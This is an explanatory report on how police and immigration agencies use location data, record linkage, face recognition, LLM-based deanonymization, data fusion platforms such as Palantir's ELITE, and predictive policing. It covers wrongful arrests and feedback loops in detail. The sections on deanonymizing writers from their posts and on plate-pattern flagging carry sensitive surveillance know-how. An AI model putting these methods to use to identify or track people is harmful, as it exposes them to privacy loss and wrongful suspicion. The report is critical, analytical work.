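According to Citizen Lab, the advertising industry admits that much of its location data is inaccurate. Some brokers guess the city from a phone's IP address when they have nothing better. Gravy told suppliers that coordinates should have at least five decimal places, a precision of about one metre, and the FTC concluded that they could show which room a person was in. But extra digits don't make a measurement more accurate. According to EFF, apps with precise-location permission get estimates accurate to within about 160 feet, and sometimes to within 10. An error of 100 feet could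 place a person in the house next door.

Rounded coordinates can look more precise than they are. Verve, one of the four companies EFF singled out, rounds coordinates to two decimal places, which narrows a location only to an area of about half a square mile. A mapping tool can still show that location as a pin on a particular house.

False location points are harder to measure. A phone's owner can install an app that reports a fake position, and a dishonest app maker has a financial reason to invent coordinates. InMobi, another of the four advertising companies, tells developers that ads with location data typically earn more. The number of fake points in a police product is unknown.

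Citizen Lab argues that errors hardly matter when police are following a chosen target, since 90% of the data could be wrong as long as it includes the target's identifier. That holds only if the target's own location points are accurate, and it doesn't hold for a search that starts from a place. One bad point can put an innocent person's phone at a burglary, while the burglar's phone may be missing because the burglar refused to share location. The six phones in Goliad County were leads to check, and so are matches between a phone and a name. A teenager's phone may lead to a parent's name, and even the Swiss agents, which were instructed to stop when evidence was weak, named one wrong person out of 19.

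### What regulators have stopped

In January 2025 the FTC barred Gravy Analytics and Venntel from selling sensitive location data, such as visits to clinics and places of worship (FTC, 2025). It also banned Mobilewalla from collecting data from online ad auctions for any purpose except bidding. The FTC had never before alleged that such collection was unfair. The order does not apply to other bidders.

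Kochava agreed to a similar settlement in May 2026, after nearly four years of litigation. The law firm Proskauer (2026) notes that the settlement lasts ten years, while comparable earlier orders lasted 20, and that its definition of sensitive places omits union offices and places that mainly serve LGBTQ+ people. On October 30, Scaturro and Zenda (2026) reported in *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* that little was stopping other companies from selling data on visits to hospitals and abortion clinics.

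Penlink says its suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive places. Removing a visit to a clinic protects that visit, but the remaining data still shows where the phone spends nights and working days, which can identify its owner. State laws may go further. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia have passed new limits on the trade. Virginia's law took effect on July 1, 2026, and bans all sales of precise location data, as CybersecAsia reported, so it covers homes and offices as well as clinics.

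## What does automated analysis add to the records?

Software can infer things that no single record states, such as whether two records describe the same person, who knows whom, or whose face is in a photograph. The next officer or program to use one of these inferences may treat it as fact.

### Deciding which records describe one person

Every later step depends on entity resolution, because a search for a person brings up only the records that software has already attached to that person. American databases have few identifiers in common, so the software compares names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers, which people change, share and misspell. Suppose a police system in a city of 1,000,000 people holds these three records:

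| Record | Name | Born | Address | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car registration | Maria Lopez | 14 March 1988 | 12 Oak Street | none |
| Electricity account | M. Lopez | none | 12 Oak Street | 555-0142 |
| Arrest warrant | Marta Lopez | 2 June 1961 | none | 555-0142 |

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the classic method for comparing such records in 1969. The software starts from the odds that two records picked at random belong to one person, here about one in a million. It then multiplies by a ratio for each field that both records contain:

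odds that both records describe one person = starting odds × ratio for each field

The ratio is how many times more likely an agreement or disagreement is if the records describe one person rather than two. For example, it might be 1,000 for the same surname and initial, 300,000 for the same address and 500,000 for the same phone number. It might be 1/10 for a different first name, because some people use nicknames, and 1/30 for a different birth date, because clerks make typing errors.

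The car registration then matches the electricity account at 300 to 1, and the electricity account matches the warrant at 500 to 1. Compared directly, the registration and the warrant come out at 300,000 to 1 against a match. In this example, Marta is Maria's mother, the two live together, and the electricity account is Marta's. A program that linked every pair with good odds, then merged all the connected records, would put all three into one profile and attach Marta's warrant to Maria's car. The 300 to 1 figure is misleading because the ratios assume that two different people are strangers, but a mother and daughter often share a surname and an address.

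A program that also compared the registration with the warrant would catch the conflict. Requiring higher odds that two records belong to the same person before joining them would prevent some false matches too, but it would leave other people's records unjoined, such as those of a woman who changes her surname and moves house.

An officer who opens the merged profile sees a name, a plate and a warrant. Unless the system shows how likely the match is to be correct, an incorrect match looks the same as a correct one. Checking the three records for errors would not help Maria, because each is accurate and the only mistake was linking them.

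### Associates and routines

Link analysis treats people, cars, phones and addresses as points, and shared records as lines between them. Flock's Nova, for example, links vehicles to their owners and associates. According to EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), filed in the Norfolk appeal, Nova combines plate records with credit-bureau data, property records and social media. A Flock employee said the links it can follow include marriage and gang affiliation.

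If each person on the chart has 50 links, an officer can reach 50 people in one step, up to 2,500 in two and up to 125,000 in three, although overlaps between people's circles make the real totals smaller. A link also shows little about the relationship, since a drug dealer's supplier and his landlord may both appear as people he phones every month. In the Lopez example, the bad merge would also link Maria to all of her mother's associates.

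Pattern-of-life inference means working out a person's routine from the times and places in their records. The simplest case is finding a home and a workplace. Software can also look for journeys that depart from a routine or resemble journeys criminals have made. EPIC cites a November 2025 Associated Press investigation into a Border Patrol programme that used plate readers to flag drivers with suspicious travel patterns. Local police then stopped some of them, giving a traffic violation as the reason. MeriTalk reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, also has a plate-scanning tool meant to pick out movements and patterns that investigators might miss.

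A quick drive to the border and back could be a smuggling run or a visit to a cheaper dentist in Mexico. If an officer finds such a trip suspicious, a court can ask the officer to explain why, but a driver whom software has flagged may never learn which features of the trip triggered the flag.

### Matching faces

Face-recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, designed so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. A search compares the list for a new photograph with every stored list and returns the faces whose lists are most similar. Clearview AI built its database by copying photographs from websites and social media, and European regulators have fined it for doing so. Reason reports that ICE has signed contracts worth at least $3,614,000 with the company.

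Plain-language image search works in a similar way. A model gives similar numbers to a picture and to words that describe it, and the search returns the photographs closest to the officer's words. According to EPIC, Flock's patent for its search tool mentions sorting people by sex and race. Both kinds of search rank only what is in the database, so if the right face or car is missing, the closest wrong one may still rank first.

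Facial recognition match scores are easy to misread. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon after software rated him a "93 percent match" for a man suspected of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. He argues in his lawsuit that the score measures how similar two images are and that the detective treated it as near-certainty, according to a summary in Ground News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

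Suppose one innocent face in 100,000 would score 93 or more against a given photograph, and the database holds 10 million faces. About 100 innocent people would then score that high. Even if the culprit were also in the database and scored as well as they did, each match would have only about a 1% chance of being correct.

Dillon's complaint also alleges that the detective ignored plate-reader records showing none of Dillon's vehicles near the restaurant. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face database, maintains that it had proper safeguards, according to WUSF's *AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026).

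### Wrongful arrests

Sources differ on how many people American police have wrongly arrested after a false face match. The Washington Post found at least eight by January 2025, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). By late April 2026, Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had named 14, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 on June 10. WUSF's list of states with known cases that month did not include Kentucky, where police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a bad cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His case brings the public total to at least 16 as of November 2026.

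The true number is probably higher, since police often don't have to disclose that they used face recognition. Nobody knows how many searches they run, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

The case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail, shows how a weak match can seem more reliable as it passes from person to person. A woman had impersonated customers at banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator emailed her picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that software had identified the woman as Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the woman as Williams, a suspect in Montgomery County's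 investigation, so the match looked like the work of another police force. The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the women looked alike, but did not check whether Williams, who had never been to Maryland, could have been there.

Witnesses are a poor check on false facial recognition matches. At least seven of the wrongful arrests followed a photo line-up in which police placed the software's choice among pictures of other people, according to Yu and Wessler. The software had picked that person for looking like the suspect, and the witness picked them for the same reason.

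People disagree about how much the software is to blame. Yu and Wessler point out that several studies have found more false matches for people of colour, women, and younger and older people, and that most of the known victims are Black. Williams and Dillon, however, are both white. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in federal tests. Better algorithms would probably have prevented some of these arrests, but they would not have made the Maryland detectives check where Williams had been.

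In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The Florence police already had a policy of using face matches only as leads. Detroit went further when it settled a wrongful-arrest case, and no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

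### Identifying people from what they write

The methods described so far mostly need structured data, such as a date of birth or a list of coordinates. Large language models can work with ordinary writing, in which people mention their city, their job, an old employer or a child's school without giving a name.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify people from their online posts. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew their identities. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed the names, handles and links, and an AI agent then searched the web for the person. The agent identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between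 $1 and $4.

In a harder test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews in which they had talked about their past research. Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some identifying details. The agent seems to have identified nine of the scientists correctly and misidentified two, but the researchers had to judge those matches by hand and could not be sure of them.

The researchers also built a system that compares two sets of profiles without searching the web. When they set it so that 99% of the matches it made were correct, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. An older technique, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, linked 0.1%. At the same accuracy, the new system matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums.

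People who publish their LinkedIn address are not trying to hide, so careful users would be harder to identify. The researchers expect the agent to name the wrong person about as often for ordinary accounts as for their test accounts, where it did so 7.4% of the time. Wrong names would therefore make up a larger share of the results for careful users. If an agency ran the agent on 10,000 careful users and it correctly identified only 5% of them, the agency would get 500 right names and 740 wrong ones, for between $10,000 and $40,000. An investigator would still have to work out which names were right.

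These experiments date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better. The Swiss agents that identified people from phone locations cost about as much. An agent that can do both could guess who wrote an anonymous post and check the guess against a location trace, or start with the trace and check it against posts.

### How immigration agencies combine these tools

A data fusion platform joins many databases so that a user can search them as one. ICE buys such platforms from Palantir, an American software company. Officers use an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). Five ICE officials quoted in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) said the app comes on every deportation officer's phone. One officer told Loftus that new recruits could open it before their background checks were complete.

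The ELITE app shows officers a map of the United States with pins for people whom ICE might deport. Each pin opens a file with the person's name, photograph, date of birth and immigration number, plus a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to live at the pinned address. Officers can filter the pins or draw a shape on the map to select everyone inside it. These details come from a user guide that 404 Media published in January 2026, as summarised in Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*.

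Some of the data sources are well documented. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, confirms in the *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* entry of its AI inventory that Palantir supplies the system. The entry describes language models that extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and lists ICE's enforcement database as a source. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* explains that the user guide also lists the federal health department as a source of addresses.

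In January 2026 officials at Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people on low incomes, improperly gave ICE data about millions of people, and ICE passed it to Palantir. More than 20 state attorneys general revealed this in a July court filing, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Palantir told NPR that the data had been purged, but deleting the file would not by itself remove any address that an officer had already copied into a lead.

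There is less evidence about other data sources. Knutson (2026), in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show*, reported in October that, according to internal documents, ICE gave Palantir voter data and the company was preparing to load it into a tool it had built for the agency. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, cites procurement records showing that ICE plans to pay LexisNexis, one of the largest data brokers, millions of dollars for data that it can feed into a Palantir platform. A purchase plan is weaker evidence than a user guide, because it doesn't establish which platform will hold the data or whether officers will see it. ICE has also bought phone-location tools, according to NDTV, but no public document shows whether their data reaches ELITE.

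ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million through 2027 for a platform called ImmigrationOS, Fortune (2026) reported. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) could not establish whether the contract covers ELITE, and found no public information on how accurate ELITE's scores are.

DHS maintains that ELITE produces only cleaned-up addresses, which officers check, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision with legal effects. For that reason, it exempted the tool from the extra safeguards that federal policy requires for high-impact AI, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). But officers need an address to arrest someone, and an ICE officer's testimony in an Oregon case suggests that ELITE's map also helps them decide where to go. Skinner's *Repression as a service* (2026) quotes him explaining that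 officers would pass over a lone house with a 10% chance that the target lived there and choose a denser area.

A cluster of low-scoring pins can make a street look promising even when most of the pins are wrong. Suppose 20 pins on one street each have an independent 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one target lives there is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), but on average 18 of the 20 targets live somewhere else, and officers who knock at their pinned addresses will meet other people.

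ICE officers can check identities on the street with Mobile Fortify, an app that photographs a face or fingerprints and sends them to government matching systems. These systems draw on more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). DHS classes the app as high-impact. When DHS published its inventory in January 2026, the app had been in use for eight months, but ICE had not finished assessing its impact or set up a way for people to contest a result. By June, ICE was planning to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand police agencies, according to Cox's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026).

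When agencies share data, they can also share the mistakes in it. Court records from Maine show that ICE's files on people can be used to screen travellers at the border, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. If ICE had the wrong person's warrant in a file, a border officer could act on it without seeing the records behind it.

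### Is it a new kind of surveillance or a cheaper one?

EPIC argues in its Norfolk brief that AI makes plate readers a different kind of surveillance. Software can now find connections and suspicious patterns that no officer asked for, in more data than people could review by hand.

One counterargument is that most of this is old work done faster. Detectives drew charts of suspects' associates long before computers did, and brokers were selling police files on almost any adult to police years before language models. In 2007, John Krumm used a simple program to match names to location data. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents in their own experiments used clues a skilled investigator would also have spotted, but at a lower cost.

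That reply is right about skilled people but weaker about older software, which linked one Hacker News account in a thousand, while the new system linked nearly half. Until recently, a person had to read what people wrote, which limited how many people an agency could examine. If an investigator needs three hours per account, 10,000 accounts would take one person about 15 years, so nobody would begin without a reason to pick those accounts. At $1 to $4 per account, an agency could use the new system to analyze all 10,000 and look for a reason afterwards.

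A large enough fall in the cost of surveillance changes whom the police look at. When it cost more, they usually had to suspect someone first, but the Border Patrol programme searched everyone's journeys for people to suspect. A simple rule, such as flagging any car that reaches the border and returns within a day, could do the same without machine learning, so a law that restricted only AI would not cover it.

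## How does predictive policing work?

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and directs police accordingly. Police departments began with these forecasts, and the Border Patrol and some software companies now look for suspicious journeys as well.

### Forecasting places

PredPol, the best-known place-based system, estimates the crime rate in each small area of a city so that police can patrol the areas with the highest rates. Los Angeles and other cities used it. Its designers, George Mohler and colleagues, took the mathematics from earthquake research. An earthquake makes aftershocks more likely for a while, and a burglary seems to have a similar effect, because burglars often come back to the same house or try one nearby. Statisticians call this kind of model self-exciting. According to *Statistical physics of crime* (2014),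 researchers tested the model on Los Angeles burglary records.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for one area, or cell:

rate(t) = μ + sum over past crimes i of θ × ω × exp(−ω × (t − tᵢ))

The rate is the number of crimes expected per day at time t. The background rate μ (mu) is the rate the cell would have with no recent crime. Past crime i happened at time tᵢ, so t − tᵢ is the number of days since it happened. θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω (omega) determines how quickly that effect fades. The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the police's own records. It estimates how likely each crime is to have followed from an earlier one, adjusts the three numbers to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

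Take a cell with a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, or one every 20 days. Let θ be 0.3 and ω be 0.1 per day, so that ten burglaries set off three more and the effect halves about every week. These values are invented for illustration. The cell had burglaries 2, 10 and 40 days ago:

| Days since burglary | exp(−0.1 × days) | Added to the rate (× 0.3 × 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.0246 |
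| 10 | 0.368 | 0.0110 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.0005 |

The three burglaries add 0.036, which brings the rate to 0.086 a day. The cell ranks above a neighbour with a steady background rate of 0.08 and no recent burglaries. If two days pass without another burglary, the cell's rate falls to just under 0.08 and the neighbour ranks higher. Even at 0.086, the chance of a burglary on a given day is only about 8%, so officers sent there would usually find nothing.

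In older, simpler hotspot mapping, an analyst plots past crimes and looks for dense clusters. Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme that began in 2011, did this with gun crime. Analysts drew boxes around the densest clusters on a heat map, and the police kept each box as a "LASER Zone" for at least nine months. There were 40 zones in December 2018, according to the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. Officers spent spare time on duty in the zones, and the department recorded the hours as "dosage". They also looked for buildings connected to the crimes, and could seek an eviction or a change to a business's permit.

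PredPol's formula uses only crime records, with no information about race, income or who has a criminal record. As Ensign and colleagues point out, it therefore forecasts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

### When patrols supply the data

Police learn about a crime when somebody reports it or when an officer comes across it. Officers come across crime only where they go, so a forecast that directs patrols also affects the records used to make the next forecast.

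Suppose two districts each have 10 unreported crimes a week that a patrol would find. Police have previously recorded 11 crimes in district A and 10 in district B, and each week they send the patrol to the district with more recorded crimes. After a week the totals are 21 and 10, and after a year they are 531 and 10. A now looks 53 times worse in the records, although both districts have the same amount of crime.

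Few departments would send every patrol to one place. Ensign and colleagues studied a rule that picks the officer's district at random each day, with odds that match each district's share of recorded crime. They modelled it as an urn with a ball for each recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. The colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes, and finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour. If the districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck and on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it started with 609 and 379, the numbers of past incidents in Oakland's two busiest areas, the split would stay close to 62 to 38 indefinitely, even with equal crime in both districts.

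Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's method in a 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California. They used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived, then compared that with where the software would send police. In the simulation, police repeatedly returned to the same neighbourhoods, and the forecasts drifted far from the estimated pattern of drug use. Those neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). Because the patrols were simulated, the study shows that the method can produce this pattern but not how often it has done so in practice.

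When crime rates differ, the urn's long-run result is more extreme. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to one district and an 11% chance in the other, the share of patrols going to the second district eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. If the police keep every record and the two districts start level, the second district's count would have to grow about 31-billion-fold (9¹¹) before it received nine patrols in ten. Dropping old records, as PredPol does, speeds this up. When 1% of records were dropped each day, the simulated Oakland patrols moved towards a single area within 1,000 days.

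The usual reply is that much of the data comes from victims, who call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues also include these reports in their model. The table shows the long-run share of patrols that goes to the busier of two districts. The last column applies their formula to the case where victims' reports and crimes that officers discover count equally.

| Districts | Share matching true crime | Officers' finds only | Finds and victim reports |
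|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% chance of finding a crime | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| Oakland's two busiest areas | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| Oakland's busiest area and a random one | 61% | 100% | 66% |

Victim reports therefore remove most, but not all, of the error in this model. The argument for using them is strongest for burglary and car theft, which victims usually notice and often report, and weakest for drug possession, which has no victim to call the police. PredPol's designers tested their model on burglary, while Lum and Isaac used drug crimes. A department that used only victims' reports would avoid the feedback loop, at least in the model.

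The model assumes that people in every district report crime at the same rate, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If residents of one district distrust the police and rarely call them, forecasts will understate crime there. The model also assumes that patrols find crime without preventing any. A patrol that scared burglars away would reduce recorded crime in its district, which would work against the feedback loop.

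Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix that filters the data going into the software, without changing the software itself. If 90% of patrols go to one district, police leave out 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other district. If the two districts have equal crime, officers might find 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second, and nine from each would go into the data. In their simulations, this brought PredPol's forecasts back to around the true rates, although the forecasts stayed noisy. A police chief might find it hard to explain why the department was leaving out nine in ten of the crimes found in the first district, even if they were left out only of the forecast.

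### Scoring people

Person-based systems estimate who is likely to commit a crime or be the victim of one. Chicago's police began using the Strategic Subject List in 2012. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it with $3.8 million in federal grants to estimate each person's chance of shooting someone or being shot in the next 18 months.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists eight inputs to the fifth version of the department's risk model: how many times someone had been a shooting victim, how many times they had been a victim of serious assault, their age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, for illegal weapons and for drugs, their gang affiliation, and whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling. Younger people scored higher. The sixth version left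 out drug arrests and gang affiliation.

Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, and by July 2018 that meant 399,412 people. The department had no identification number for people it had never arrested, so they got no score even after being shot, and the list left out some of the people it was supposed to protect.

Officers and outreach workers visited some people on the list to warn them and offer social services. Commanders could also use the scores to help choose people for tougher prosecution, and someone who had been visited could face harsher charges at their next arrest. Because the same score covered both potential victims and potential gunmen, an officer could not tell from it whether someone needed help or needed to be watched.

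Many police misunderstood the list. About 16% of the people on it were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the figure at around 95%, and an intelligence officer thought everyone on it was a gang member. The scores counted arrests even if they had ended in acquittal or no charge. Chicago did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so for almost a year officers were reading 18-month forecasts that had expired. The department shut the programme down on November 1, 2019, after its federal funding had run out.

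Operation LASER also had a list of people, and its method needed no machine learning. In each police area, analysts gave people points:

- 5 for gang membership
- 5 for being on parole or probation
- 5 for any past arrest with a handgun
- 5 for any violent crime on their record
- 1 for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, which staff explained as a stop whose written record mentioned a gun

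A gang member on probation with a handgun arrest, a violent crime and four such contacts would have 24 points. The 12 people with the most points became the area's "Chronic Offenders". From 2017 the rules gave 5 points for each recent violent arrest and each recent gun incident, so totals could be much higher.

Software from Palantir then produced a bulletin on each person, with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts. The bulletin stated that the person was not wanted and that being listed was no reason to detain them. But the programme's guidance told officers they could stop and interview listed people, and a stop that produced another record mentioning a gun would add another point. Suggested follow-up included letters, parole checks and home visits. Deputies in Pasco County, Florida, took home visits much further.

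In practice, police areas did not apply the list's rules consistently. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General visited eight areas and found that two did not use the points, five took informal suggestions from officers, and three listed people whose arrests were only for property crime. Two areas did nothing with their lists, while another told patrol officers to try to contact everyone on its list every day. Most listed people had little or no recorded contact with police as a result of being listed. The department suspended the list in August 2018 and ended the rest of LASER in 2019. A police spokesman called the data "inconsistent", according to a news report that Government Technology republished.

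### Flagging journeys

The Border Patrol programme that searched everyone's travel for suspects uses a different kind of prediction, because it can flag a driver with no criminal record. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, reconstructed it for the Associated Press from thousands of pages of records and interviews with eight former officials.

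The agency collects plate reads from its own cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, and from other federal agencies, local police and private companies. Software works out each vehicle's "pattern of life" and flags unusual movements for a person to inspect. Agents have been suspicious of short trips to the border region, backcountry roads, rental cars and routes that seem to avoid checkpoints. Tau and Burke could not find out exactly how the software defines a quick trip or an odd route.

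A federal agent who thinks a flagged car is worth searching contacts local police, sometimes in a WhatsApp group. A local officer then finds a traffic violation, such as speeding or a badly placed air freshener, and pulls the car over. American courts generally allow such a stop if the violation is real, whatever the officer's motive. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the wall hides the federal tip. The officer questions the driver about the journey and often asks to search the car.

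In 2022, Alek Schott, a Houston man, drove to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the border and drove back. At the Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped him. The stated reason was that he had drifted over a lane line, which dashcam video disproved. The deputies held him for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," said Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped him. Schott sued. A Texas jury has since sided with him, according to the ACLU article *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026).

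A stop can lead to arrest and legal bills even when the driver is innocent. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was carrying parcels from South Carolina to the Mexican border when a local officer, acting at the Border Patrol's request, stopped him for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The search turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer explained that customers had paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually gave up trying to keep the money and the truck, but by then the employer had spent about $20,000 on lawyers.

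Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that it uses plate readers to find threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and the Constitution. It declined to describe particular uses, citing national security. It said the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the country, though it mostly works within 100 miles of the border. Within days, lawmakers questioned whether the programme was legal, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

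A former official defended the programme as a more sophisticated version of what agents had always done, which was to develop hunches about smugglers' routes and find a lawful reason to stop a car. Another claimed that 85% of his searches found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A third, from a different region, knew of no seizure from plate patterns alone. None of them offered records. Agents who learn from their own stops risk a feedback loop like the one in patrol data, because they search only the drivers who fit the pattern and never find out what the others were carrying.

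The Border Patrol also uses financial data. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington State and Texas. In May 2026, one of these teams looked at the finances of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana from a licensed cannabis farm in California. A state police sergeant stopped him for a partly hidden number plate, then found marijuana in the car. Olson learned the real reason for the stop only when his defence received a federal document during the criminal case.

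The flag on Olson led police to drugs, but a court that knew only about his number plate could not have asked how the team chose him. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Cox that "genuine probable cause cannot be synthetically generated". The sergeant had a separate reason for the stop, so secrecy is a stronger objection than a lack of probable cause. CBP described the teams' work as "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. CBP has refused to say how it got the financial records, according to EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*.

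Gaps in the data can also lead police to doubt a driver who is telling the truth. Grace Knowles, a young woman from Virginia on a road trip, told Stanley that an officer stopped her after she left New Orleans in September 2025 and mentioned "suspicious travel patterns". He asked her to prove she had been in the city, because his system had no record of her car there. She showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. Only her account of the stop is public, and it is not known which agency's software the officer used.

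### Newer tools

Local police can now buy software that looks for suspicious journeys. Flock has promoted a feature called Multi-State Insights, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*. Stanley noticed Flock advertising alerts for suspicious journeys in July 2025. A year later, Wired obtained files on a newer Flock system, OS Investigate, which some departments already use. Officers can ask it open-ended questions about plate reads, arrest records, case files and data bought from brokers.

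OS Investigate can also generate leads automatically, from prompts that users can edit, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. Flock designed its planned search controls for searches that a person starts. An auditor can ask an officer why she looked up a plate, but if software produced the lead, it is more useful to ask who wrote the prompt and what they told the software to look for.

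British police have a similar tool. Their number-plate network has more than 12,000 fixed cameras and nearly 1,900 mobile ones, and officers used to search it for particular vehicles. A "find and profile" app now uses machine learning to pick out journeys that resemble those of gangs moving drugs between cities and smaller towns, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys*. RUSI's *Police.AI* predicts that AI tools, including predictive analytics, will spread across the country's police forces. The European Union, by contrast, has banned some predictions about whether a particular person will commit a crime.

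## Do these tools help to solve or prevent crime?

Fixed plate readers probably reduce car theft a little, but there is little good evidence that they reduce other crime. Forecasting software has predicted where crime will happen more accurately than police analysts, but field trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia did not show that patrolling by forecast prevents more crime than patrolling by other methods. About 66% of American police agencies with more than 100 officers had plate readers by 2016, but there have been few rigorous studies of them, according to the National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers*.

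### Plate readers and car theft

The strongest experiments are more than ten years old and tested cameras on patrol cars. In northern Virginia, Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent camera-equipped patrols to places where thieves often stole cars, and found no detectable effect on theft. In Arizona, similar patrols recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests, but thefts did not fall. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists and former police officers, describe both experiments in City Journal. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reports that in another Arizona study, car theft fell in the weeks after patrols on which officers checked plates by hand, but not after patrols that used readers.

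Small trials can easily miss a modest effect, because car thefts vary by chance. A district that expects 100 a year will often have 90 or 110. Researchers who compare two equal groups, and want an 80% chance of detecting an 11% fall, need roughly this many thefts in each:

thefts per group ≈ 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.11)² ≈ 1,300

The 2.8 comes from the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection). Real trials need more, because theft also varies for reasons other than chance.

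Cameras on poles watch a road all day, so they might work better than a few patrol cars. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examines a network of nearly 100 fixed readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police solved more car thefts and robberies after the readers were installed, especially in areas with the most readers. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other differences between cases. Charlotte also had a real-time crime centre and many ordinary cameras at the time.

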